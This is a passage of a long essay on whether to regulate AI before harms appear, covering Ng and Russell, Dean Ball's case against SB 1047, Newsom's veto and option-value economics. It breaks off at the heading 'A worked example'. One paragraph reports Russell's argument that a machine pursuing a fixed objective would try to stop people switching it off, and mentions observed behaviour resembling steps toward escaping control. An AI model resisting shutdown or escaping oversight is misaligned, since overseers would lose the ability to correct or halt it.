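# Regulating AI before it is built: the "don't regulate hypotheticals" objection and the lead-time argument

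## The objection and the lead-time argument in outline

Preemptive regulation of artificial intelligence means making rules for AI systems, or for harms from them, before those systems or harms exist. The question of whether to do this comes up mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the stronger systems that may follow. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses "transformative AI" for a system that would cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

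Critics of preemptive rules raise the hypotheticals objection, that governments should not write rules for technology or harms that have not yet appeared because such rules are guesses. Supporters answer with the lead-time argument, that governments must start writing rules before anyone has proved the danger because waiting for proof would not leave enough time to finish them.

Much of the dispute depends on two lengths of time, both measured from when evidence persuades governments, not from the first signs of danger. Response time is how long it takes to have a rule in force and applied. Warning time is how long it takes for the harm that the rule should prevent to occur. Suppose a household beside a river needs two days to buy and stack sandbags. If a flood warning it believes comes three days ahead, it can wait for the warning before buying them. If the warning comes only twelve hours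 ahead, the household needs to have sandbags stored already, even though they take up space in years without floods.

### Ng, Russell and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the objection its best-known image. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the news site Fusion first published, he said he does not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars in hundreds of years, and crowding there may then be a pressing problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The interview had appeared by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) reposted it on the robotics site Robohub.

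At a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, Ng shortened the remark to a single sentence comparing worry about killer robots with worry about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version with a new ending, "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", and contrasts it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. A comment about machines turning evil in some distant century thus became a reply to concerns about weapons that armed forces were already considering.

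Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng by name in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long a solution takes to prepare and carry out. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also rejected the Mars comparison, because companies and governments are already investing heavily in more capable AI, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what it would breathe, drink or eat there.

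Russell had used another image of a distant arrival before Ng spoke, so some readers are wrong to take it as an answer to Ng. In April 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014), Russell among them, asked in the Huffington Post how people would respond to a message from a superior alien civilization announcing its arrival in a few decades. They were sure that people would not just promise to leave the lights on. In the version that the Independent printed, Hawking, Russell and colleagues complained that little serious research on the risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses the image again. As TIME retells it, the aliens send an email giving 30 to 50 years' notice and receive humanity's out-of-office reply.

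Russell's reply is sound against the claim that a danger can wait just because it is distant. It is weaker against Ng's other point, that he did not know what useful work to do. In the asteroid case, astronomers know the object, its path and the date, but people disagree about these things for AI. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that warning about a long-term risk is not the same as predicting that it is imminent. They also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later. One case cannot show how often experts err in this direction, but it shows that a leading expert's confident dismissal does not guarantee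 a long wait.

Ng and Russell were also arguing mostly about research. The case for early rules needs more premises than the case for early research, because a premature law binds everyone it covers, while premature research wastes the researchers' time.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The full hypotheticals objection is below, with each premise marked as a claim about either fact or value.

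1. Before a technology exists, nobody can foresee well which harms it will bring or which rule would prevent them. (fact)
2. Rules that rest on poor foresight often miss the harm, hold back useful work and prove hard to undo. (fact)
3. Once the technology or the harm appears, governments will still have enough time to act. (fact)
4. Burdening a useful technology for nothing is a worse error than protecting people somewhat late. (value)
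5. Therefore governments should not write rules for technology or harms that have not yet appeared.

The lead-time argument has this form:

1. AI may cause harm that is severe and hard to reverse. (fact)
2. Laws, treaties, expert agencies and verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, take years to build. (fact)
3. The warning time may be shorter than the response time. (fact)
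4. Some of the work can usefully start before the evidence arrives, and an early start shortens the response time. (fact)
5. Acting too late against severe harm is a worse error than preparing for a danger that never comes. (value)
6. Therefore rule-making must begin before anyone has proved the danger.

The two lists conflict less than the slogans do. A person can believe both that foresight is poor and that institutions are slow, as Winter and Bullock do. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once adopted. They also think it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably miss its chance. Their argument rests on four assumptions: transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years; its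 capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain; a technology of such military importance will need some government oversight; and the institutions for that oversight take years to build. They conclude that governments should build capacity now and avoid heavy rules in the short term.

The objection assumes there will be enough time to regulate later, while the lead-time argument says there may not be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the objection its best factual support on this point. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades, because applications and adoption lag well behind new methods, and they reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. They think people will be better placed to prepare for the next stage once the present one has played out, and that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would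 make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they call this a median outcome, not a certainty, and the lead-time argument requires only a serious chance of a short warning. Someone can therefore accept their median and still want insurance against the faster cases. A later section covers how large that chance is and how the warning compares, in years, with the time needed to regulate.

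The value premises are harder to settle by measurement, but they are not purely matters of taste. Few people would object to a short delay in dealing with a small harm that money can repair, but most would object if the harm were millions of deaths. A needless reporting duty is also far less of a burden than a needless ban. Whether it is worse to regulate too late or needlessly therefore depends on the harm and the rule.

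### Three meanings of "hypothetical"

People who call a danger hypothetical may mean that the system does not exist, that the harm has not happened, or that nobody has shown how the system would lead to the harm. Whether an argument for waiting is good can depend on which of these they mean.

A rule is preemptive in the first sense if the system it covers does not yet exist. Frontier AI models exist and hundreds of millions of people use them, so a rule about today's models is not preemptive in this sense. Transformative AI was still only a possibility when Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, and no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened since. A licence requirement for superintelligence would be preemptive, because nobody has built such a system. The distinction may blur, however. Winter and Bullock note reports from engineers at some frontier laboratories that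 current AI systems write a large majority of the code for the next generation. A law drafted for current systems may take effect only after their successors are in use.

A harm can be hypothetical in the sense that nobody has observed it, even if the system that might cause it is already on sale. As of late 2026, AI systems have caused smaller harms, but nobody has recorded an AI system causing a catastrophe with mass deaths, so large-scale harm is still hypothetical in this sense. For harms that leave no second chance, waiting to regulate until one is observed amounts to deciding not to prevent the first.

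*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that a novel technology may cause harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists can predict where the pollutants will go without fully understanding the process. Some AI dangers are familiar in the same way. For example, a person who uses a model to break into a computer network exploits the kinds of weaknesses that security engineers have long studied.

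The route by which an AI system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe is much less settled. Russell argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective would try to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has replied that machines have no reason to preserve themselves unless people build that in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program clever enough to subvert human society could fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that a program could understand the trouble without caring about it. As of late 2026, nobody has demonstrated the whole route in the real world, although researchers have reported behaviour that resembles some of its steps.

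### What governments can do, from asking to forbidding

Regulatory measures differ greatly in what they require of a company and in how much a government must know to write them well.

| Measure | What developers must do | What the government needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering: expert staff, voluntary testing, protection of whistleblowers | Little | That the technology may matter |
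| Reporting and transparency duties | Publish or hand over safety policies, test results and accounts of incidents | Whom to ask, and about what |
| Liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance | Pay for the harm they cause | Who caused a harm, once it has happened |
| Compulsory testing | Run or undergo set tests | Which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before developing or releasing a system | How safe is safe enough |
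| Moratorium or ban | Stop | That stopping is worth the lost benefits, and whether rivals will stop too |

Governments have already taken some of the lighter steps. Winter and Bullock report that California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has similar requirements. They think a licensing system modeled on drug approval would be premature, and they see no realistic chance in the near future of a treaty banning frontier AI development.

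Ignorance of the future is a strong reason against a licence that depends on a fixed standard of safety, but a poor reason against hiring people to find out more. Some critics resist even that because they fear the abuse of power. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian may doubt that a government with new powers will keep its promise to use them with restraint. Better forecasts would not remove this worry. The lead-time argument supports an early start on whatever takes longest to build, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer a ban to a reporting duty.

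### Collingridge, the pacing problem and precaution

The tension between acting early and knowing enough is much older than the dispute over AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In the early stages of a technology, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder because firms, workers and users arrange their affairs around the technology and then defend it.

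Both sides in the AI dispute can quote Collingridge. Objectors can cite his point that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the lead-time camp can cite his point that changing the technology later is expensive. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, limiting how entrenched a technology becomes and preferring decisions that people can correct later.

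Regulation since 1980 has worked better than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, especially where regulators already understood how the damage came about. Car pollution, for example, was cleaned up after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power did well instead because engineers could build several layers of protection into a limited number of facilities run by competent organisations. The article counts catching up as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss happens along the way. It also finds that risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities have proved difficult to control, and general-purpose AI fits that description uncomfortably well.

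A related idea, the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than law. Russell said in a World Economic Forum podcast about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI experiments that the technology was moving very fast and that governments tend to move very slowly. The pacing problem concerns only speed, whereas Collingridge's difficulty concerns knowledge and entrenchment and would exist even if legislatures acted quickly. Winter and Bullock add that institutions misjudge exponential growth. Their example is the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. These points don't prove that rules must come early, since a government might instead speed up its procedures or, as the pause letter proposed, slow the technology.

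The precautionary principle, which concerns how to act under uncertainty, comes in several forms. The weak form holds only that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm, so a government can still weigh costs. The European Union's version, as Winter and Bullock describe it, requires an analysis of the costs of regulating and of failing to regulate. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so nobody may do something that might endanger public health or safety without first proving it safe. Winter and Bullock reject the strong form because every revolutionary technology carries some risk and because a prohibition may do more harm than what it forbids.

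Some scholars defend a narrower version of the strong principle that applies only to catastrophes, arguing that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt that it makes clear what to do about AI. If democracies hold back, authoritarian states might develop AI instead, and a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Since both restraint and development could lead to catastrophe, the principle no longer favors either one, and the choice again depends on estimates of probability.

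Permissionless innovation starts from the opposite presumption, that people should be free to develop and release new technology without prior approval, while governments enforce existing laws and encourage "soft law" such as voluntary standards. Its best-known advocate in the AI debate is Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy. The position accepts that harm occurs and relies on existing law and later correction to deal with it. Winter and Bullock object that its appeal usually depends on an unstated assumption that AI will never become extremely powerful, since almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. The comparison shows that supporters of permissionless innovation need a view about how capable AI will become and how soon, so they have to make the kind of forecast that people who raise the hypotheticals objection distrust. It does not show that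 AI will be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

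## The case for waiting until the technology exists

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, made one of the most detailed cases for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. The bill was preemptive, since it would not have applied to any model then available to the public, and Ball noted that most of its supporters agreed that existing models did not pose the dangers they had in mind.

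Ball said he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of the danger appeared soon. But researchers had wrongly believed several times that human-level AI was close, and he thought that hunches, including his own, could not justify an expensive policy. He also expected waiting to improve the law. Evidence would let legislators target the most likely risks, and it would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he thought was better suited to the job than a state.

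### Ball's three conditions

Supporters of the bill replied that things would be out of control by the time the evidence arrived. Ball answered that this could be true only if three things all happened:

1. Models leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 addressed, around $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody controls those models properly.
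3. Policymakers remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found a sudden leap in AI capability the easiest to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends less on the attacker's skill than on the size and value of the target, so a model that goes from useless to useful at hacking might suddenly put valuable, badly defended targets within reach. A model might also help someone make the COVID virus more dangerous. Ball thought people somewhat overrated this danger, because making a biological weapon also takes equipment and many physical steps, but he accepted that a motivated group could benefit from such a model.

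He listed four ways a dangerous model could end up out of control. Any one would be enough, but he doubted all four.

| How a dangerous model gets out of control | Why Ball doubted it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Its developer releases it as open source from the start, so anyone can download it | Closed-source companies led the field, and a developer would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away |
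| A closed-source developer controls it badly | Developers can monitor customers and cut them off, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards leave a pattern that the developer can detect |
| Open-source developers catch up with a dangerous closed model and release their own | Meta and Mistral have investors and employees and work in public view, and Meta seemed to take testing seriously |
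| A malicious group or state builds it | Few groups have the resources, China's government would feel threatened too, and such people would not fear a California lawsuit |

Ball admitted that nobody had good statistics on how fast developers catch misuse, and that an open model might have a dangerous capability nobody had found in a closed one.

He did not believe the claim about government indifference, which he expected to be the most contentious. During the pandemic, the US government had taken sweeping control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He thought it could seize the computers and intellectual property of every frontier laboratory under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. California's legislature had also advanced SB 1047 a long way without any evidence that models could cause a catastrophe.

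### Do all three conditions have to hold?

Ball's conditions are stricter than the lead-time argument requires. Waiting is dangerous whenever the harm can arrive before a rule is in force. That can happen without a sudden leap, if steady progress outpaces legislation. Ball later described a case of this kind. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the model was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast such abilities for years.

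Governments can also fail to act even when they are alarmed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. At the short end of Ball's range, an ordinary law could therefore come too late even if every legislator was worried. A federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, who favours strong legislation, judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) that an override would be "pretty hard to achieve", although four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

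Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model mostly concern who releases a model and who misuses it. They leave out theft and barely cover a model that does harm from inside its developer's own systems without a customer's request. In a later debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, moderated by Liron Shapira, Ball said he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Even if he is right, withholding such a model would not protect people if it were stolen or caused an accident during internal use.

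The conditions may also affect one another, which would change the chance that all three hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 30% chance and that none affects the others. The chance of all three is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. But a sudden leap would leave developers with safeguards built for weaker models and give legislatures less time to act. If a leap raised the chance of poor control to 60%, and the two together raised the chance of government failure to 70%, the combined chance would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%. A frightening leap might instead make government failure less likely by prompting governments to act, as Ball expected. Either way, he concluded only that the bad case was unlikely, and an unlikely catastrophe can still justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

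Ball's point about emergency powers is harder to answer, because a government that can halt a company's work within days can respond very quickly for that one purpose. But such powers don't give it the expertise to decide what to halt. When Washington restricted access to new models in June 2026, Ball himself objected in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that a testing program presented as voluntary was really compulsory licensing.

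### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch those models off. According to Moses, the bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

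The bill let companies choose their own safeguards. It covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training runs, allowed no private lawsuits and capped the penalties, as Salib (2025) notes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reasons differ from the hypotheticals objection. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

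One of his complaints was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. The bill would also apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

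The other was about evidence. Newsom said that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He gave as examples of better-grounded work the US AI Safety Institute's guidance, his own agencies' ongoing risk analyses, and more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" he had signed in the previous 30 days.

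Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In a press release on his California State Senate site, he complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found it hard to reconcile Newsom's call for safety protocols with his veto of a bill that mainly required companies to write and follow them.

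Newsom's demand for evidence supports waiting for harm less than it first appears to. The trajectory analysis he called for would study where capabilities are heading, so a rule based on it would still rest partly on a forecast. But he did not say what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill, so legislators could not tell when they had met his standard.

### Wrong targets, lasting rules and precedent

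Ball gave a different reason for waiting in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, so he was no longer relying on a possible stall in AI progress. He worried about path dependency, where an early rule shapes the companies and institutions that grow up around it. A government might write rules against AI that escapes control when the worse danger was a handful of companies becoming too powerful. If those rules also made it harder to publish open-source models, they would weaken something that might have spread power more widely. He added that open source might turn out to be terrible, and that nobody yet knew enough to say.

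He returned to this danger in *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026), calling the concentration of power the largest and most serious long-run risk. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. With automated forces and revenue from data centers, they might need far fewer of these people.

This is a good argument against rules that favour a few large companies, but a weaker one for having no rules, because companies also become entrenched while a government waits. Ball told Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem". A legislature would find such a company much harder to regulate than it would have been ten years earlier, which is the control half of the Collingridge dilemma.

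Ball also warned about precedent in his 2024 essay. He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislators to get used to regulating new inventions on almost entirely speculative grounds. How much this matters depends on the rule that sets the precedent. A duty to publish a safety plan, limited to companies with nine-figure training budgets, would set a much milder precedent than a duty to prove safety before selling anything.

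### Nuclear power and home taping

People who fear overregulation often point to nuclear power. The United States required licenses for private reactors from 1954, before its first full-scale commercial plant opened, so the system was partly preemptive. In the 1970s and 1980s, American reactors became much slower and more expensive to build, and orders for new ones stopped. How much of this was due to regulation is still disputed. Regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redo work. But high interest rates, one-off designs, poor management and slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry, and the effects are hard to separate.

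Nuclear power is an awkward example for the hypotheticals objection because regulators tightened many of the rules after reactors were already running, and again after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Even if regulation caused most of the cost increase, much of that regulation came after the technology existed. An essay in Persuasion against a proposed ban on superintelligence lists nuclear energy among the technologies that needed a regulatory framework.

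The example does show that unnecessary caution can kill people as well as waste money. If costly rules lead power companies to burn coal instead, people die from the smoke. *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends "risk-risk analysis" for such cases, in which officials compare the risks a rule reduces with the risks it increases.

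The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a smaller example of a law that technology soon overtook. In the late 1980s, digital audio tape recorders let ordinary people make nearly perfect copies of music, and record companies saw a threat to their existence, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device* recounts. The Act, which came into force on 28 October 1992 according to WIPO's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), set up a royalty system and required digital recorders to include technology that limited copying from copies. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes a bargain in which a levy on recording equipment paid creators and others, and in return consumers could use the equipment to copy music for themselves.

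Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, calls the law a compromise that ended nearly twenty years of dispute. But in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a portable MP3 player that took its music from a computer, because the Act's definitions left out ordinary computers. By 2002, music companies and electronics manufacturers were in dispute again, this time over products that let people copy digital music and exchange it over the internet, according to *Music Piracy and the Audio Home Recording Act* (Hall, 2002).

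But the recorders were already on sale when Congress legislated, and the affected industries had argued for years before they settled. The law still did not cover the technology that came next, because it was written for one kind of device. Its narrow definitions did have the advantage of not holding back the personal computer. An objector can fairly say that legislators who misjudge existing products will do worse with products nobody has made. Still, the Act is evidence against the idea that waiting for the technology produces a well-aimed rule.

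### Marginal risk and existing law

Some objectors want regulators to establish marginal risk first, meaning the danger that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, made this demand in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argued that existing policies already cover every new computer system, and that governments should depart from them only once they understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computers. Early internet worms were a new kind of threat that called for new policies, but in his view AI had not reached that point. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He also had not seen a meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 US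 presidential election.

a16z invests in technology companies that AI laws could cover, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. That does not make the argument wrong. Comparing AI with the alternatives is sensible, and the sponsors of SB 1047 accepted part of the idea: Salib reports that they excluded cases in which a model merely produced information already available online.

Casado's definition is narrower than the usual one, however, because he counts only a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI made familiar cyberattacks ten times cheaper, the damage could grow enormously without any new class of risk. His demand also works best for models that already exist, because researchers can compare what people achieve with and without them. Researchers can't run that comparison on a model that hasn't been built, so if governments must have the result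 before they make any rule, they have to wait for every new generation of models to arrive.

A related proposal is to punish harm under existing law. In September 2026 Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, said that existing laws on cyberattacks were probably sufficient if governments enforced and adapted them. OpenAI models had been involved in an attack on his company that summer. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) cited his remarks to argue against basing policy on "speculative catastrophe", and warned that new rules could let the biggest companies take over the market and crush open-source models.

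Existing law can work well when a court can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay for the damage, but no penalty makes up for mass deaths. Stretching old laws also causes problems. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares it to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and later have to repair. One of the paper's examples is the government's use of export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

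### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal in itself and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks, instead of restricting AI early. A resilient society can absorb an attack or accident and recover from it, regardless of who caused it or what tool they used. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

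Ball's ideas about biological weapons show how this could work. He told Wiblin that companies that synthesise DNA should check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences. If they screened everything longer than 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, someone could order pieces of 49 from several firms and join them together. So he would add outbreak monitoring and ordinary intelligence work. None of these defences is complete, but an attacker has to get past all of them. He thought trying to make such an attack impossible would require massive government intrusion into private life.

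The Competitive Enterprise Institute goes further and makes resilience the default. In a paper comparing prevention and resilience in eight scenarios, it finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But counting scenarios gives a harmless future as much weight as a catastrophic one. The institute also concedes that society may get only one chance to deal with an existential risk and that prevention is sometimes more effective.

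Resilience also takes time to build. Outbreak monitoring, vaccine factories and secure software are useful only if they are in place before an attack. A government that prefers resilience to restriction still has to act before the harm appears. Some of that work, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, needs a law.

### Holding out for a better law

Salib wrote his commentary for people who accept that AI could cause mass deaths but oppose the bills meant to prevent them. He named Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, whose objections included vague wording, state officials with too few resources and burdens on smaller firms. Salib thought these criticisms were not exactly wrong but would apply to almost any law. All laws contain some vague terms, for example, and a flexible word such as "appropriate" can help when nobody yet knows the best precautions.

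He argued that a critic who wants a better law should be able to describe it and have some reason to expect Congress to pass it. He saw no such prospect in June 2025. He also thought that a first state law could not create the conflicting patchwork critics feared, and that Congress could override the states later if one developed. This answers part of the worry that early rules are hard to undo, but it relies on Congress, which he did not expect to act.

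Salib warned that if bills like SB 1047 failed, the likely result was a worse law or none. California's experience only partly supports his warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, exactly a year after the veto, and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law requires companies to report catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers, but it is more limited than SB 1047 and has no outside audits. California waited 15 months after the veto for a law to take effect and lost some of the original bill's stronger provisions. Whether the result is worse depends on whether those provisions would have worked.

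### Ball's later views

Ball supported SB 53. He was impressed by new "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and he thought the law's transparency requirements would be useful in many possible futures. But he told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

By February 2026, Ball thought it possible that AI progress would accelerate sharply and that superintelligence would arrive within a few months to two years after automated AI research began in earnest. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he still opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that officials could design them well and feared that they would make safety worse. But he wanted independent experts to check whether companies kept their published promises. Early drafts of SB 53 had required audits without settling who would do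 them or how auditors would qualify, and Ball thought legislators had probably been right to drop the requirement. "But a premature idea is not a bad idea," he wrote, and he expected the time for such checks to come within a year or two.

After Mythos he wrote that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work. He recommended national transparency rules, government testing for security risks and a network of private auditors. He rejected nationalisation and a licensing body modelled on the US drug regulator, which he thought would put too much power over a general-purpose technology in one place.

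Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*), so he had a stake in the industry when he made his later statements. They are also more alarmed. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wrote in a September post that experts could no longer, or soon would no longer, give robust assurances that frontier systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He called for an end to the "race" and for international coordination. He went further in a Harvard lecture on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account in a student magazine. He wanted limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI, but through incentives and agreements between companies and government, because he feared that direct regulation would drive the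 work underground.

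## When waiting for information is rational

Ball expected that waiting for evidence would lead to a better law. Economists call this kind of benefit option value, the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until people know more. They developed the idea in the 1970s to decide when to build on land that nobody could later restore.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that people could develop now or later. Development would destroy it for good, and nobody yet knew how much future generations would value it, but people would learn more over time. They showed that leaving the land alone had an extra value, because people could still act on what they learned. They called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

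Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the road is worth 10 and the forest is worth either nothing or 18, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who uses the average builds the road and gains 1 on average. If the planner instead waits a year for a survey, the delay reduces the road's value to 8, but the planner can then build only if the forest turns out to be worthless. Waiting therefore gains 8 half the time, or 4 on average.

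The planner would gain nothing by waiting if workers could fully restore the forest, if the survey provided no new information, or if the planner would build regardless of the results. People who want to postpone AI rules until there is more evidence therefore need to say what evidence they expect and how it would change their minds.

### Rules and harms can both be hard to undo

The forest is still there after a year's wait because the planner controls whether the road is built. A government that postpones an AI rule keeps its own options open, but companies go on building and releasing models in the meantime, and some of those steps may be irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports delaying whichever step is harder to undo, which may be the model's release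 rather than the rule.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposing reasons for caution in dealing with pollution that builds up. Society may want to pollute less today because it might be unable to reverse the damage. It may also want to spend less on pollution control today because it can't get the money back if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Results from later climate models differ on which reason is stronger.

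AI rules have the same two sides. Companies can't recover what they spent on complying with a rule that proves pointless, and the path dependency that Ball feared could outlast the rule itself. Needless caution can also lead to deaths. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute paper *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel cites golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. Repealing such a rule, however easy, would not help the people who had already died, so ease of repeal is only part of what makes a rule reversible.

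The prospect of learning more does not always justify extra precaution either. Better information later lets people respond more precisely, which can make it reasonable to take more risk now. But people may also want to hold back now so they can cope with bad news. In the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that, for a common family of preferences, expected learning calls for more precaution only if "prudence", the desire to save for an uncertain future, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for staying flexible holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

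### A worked example

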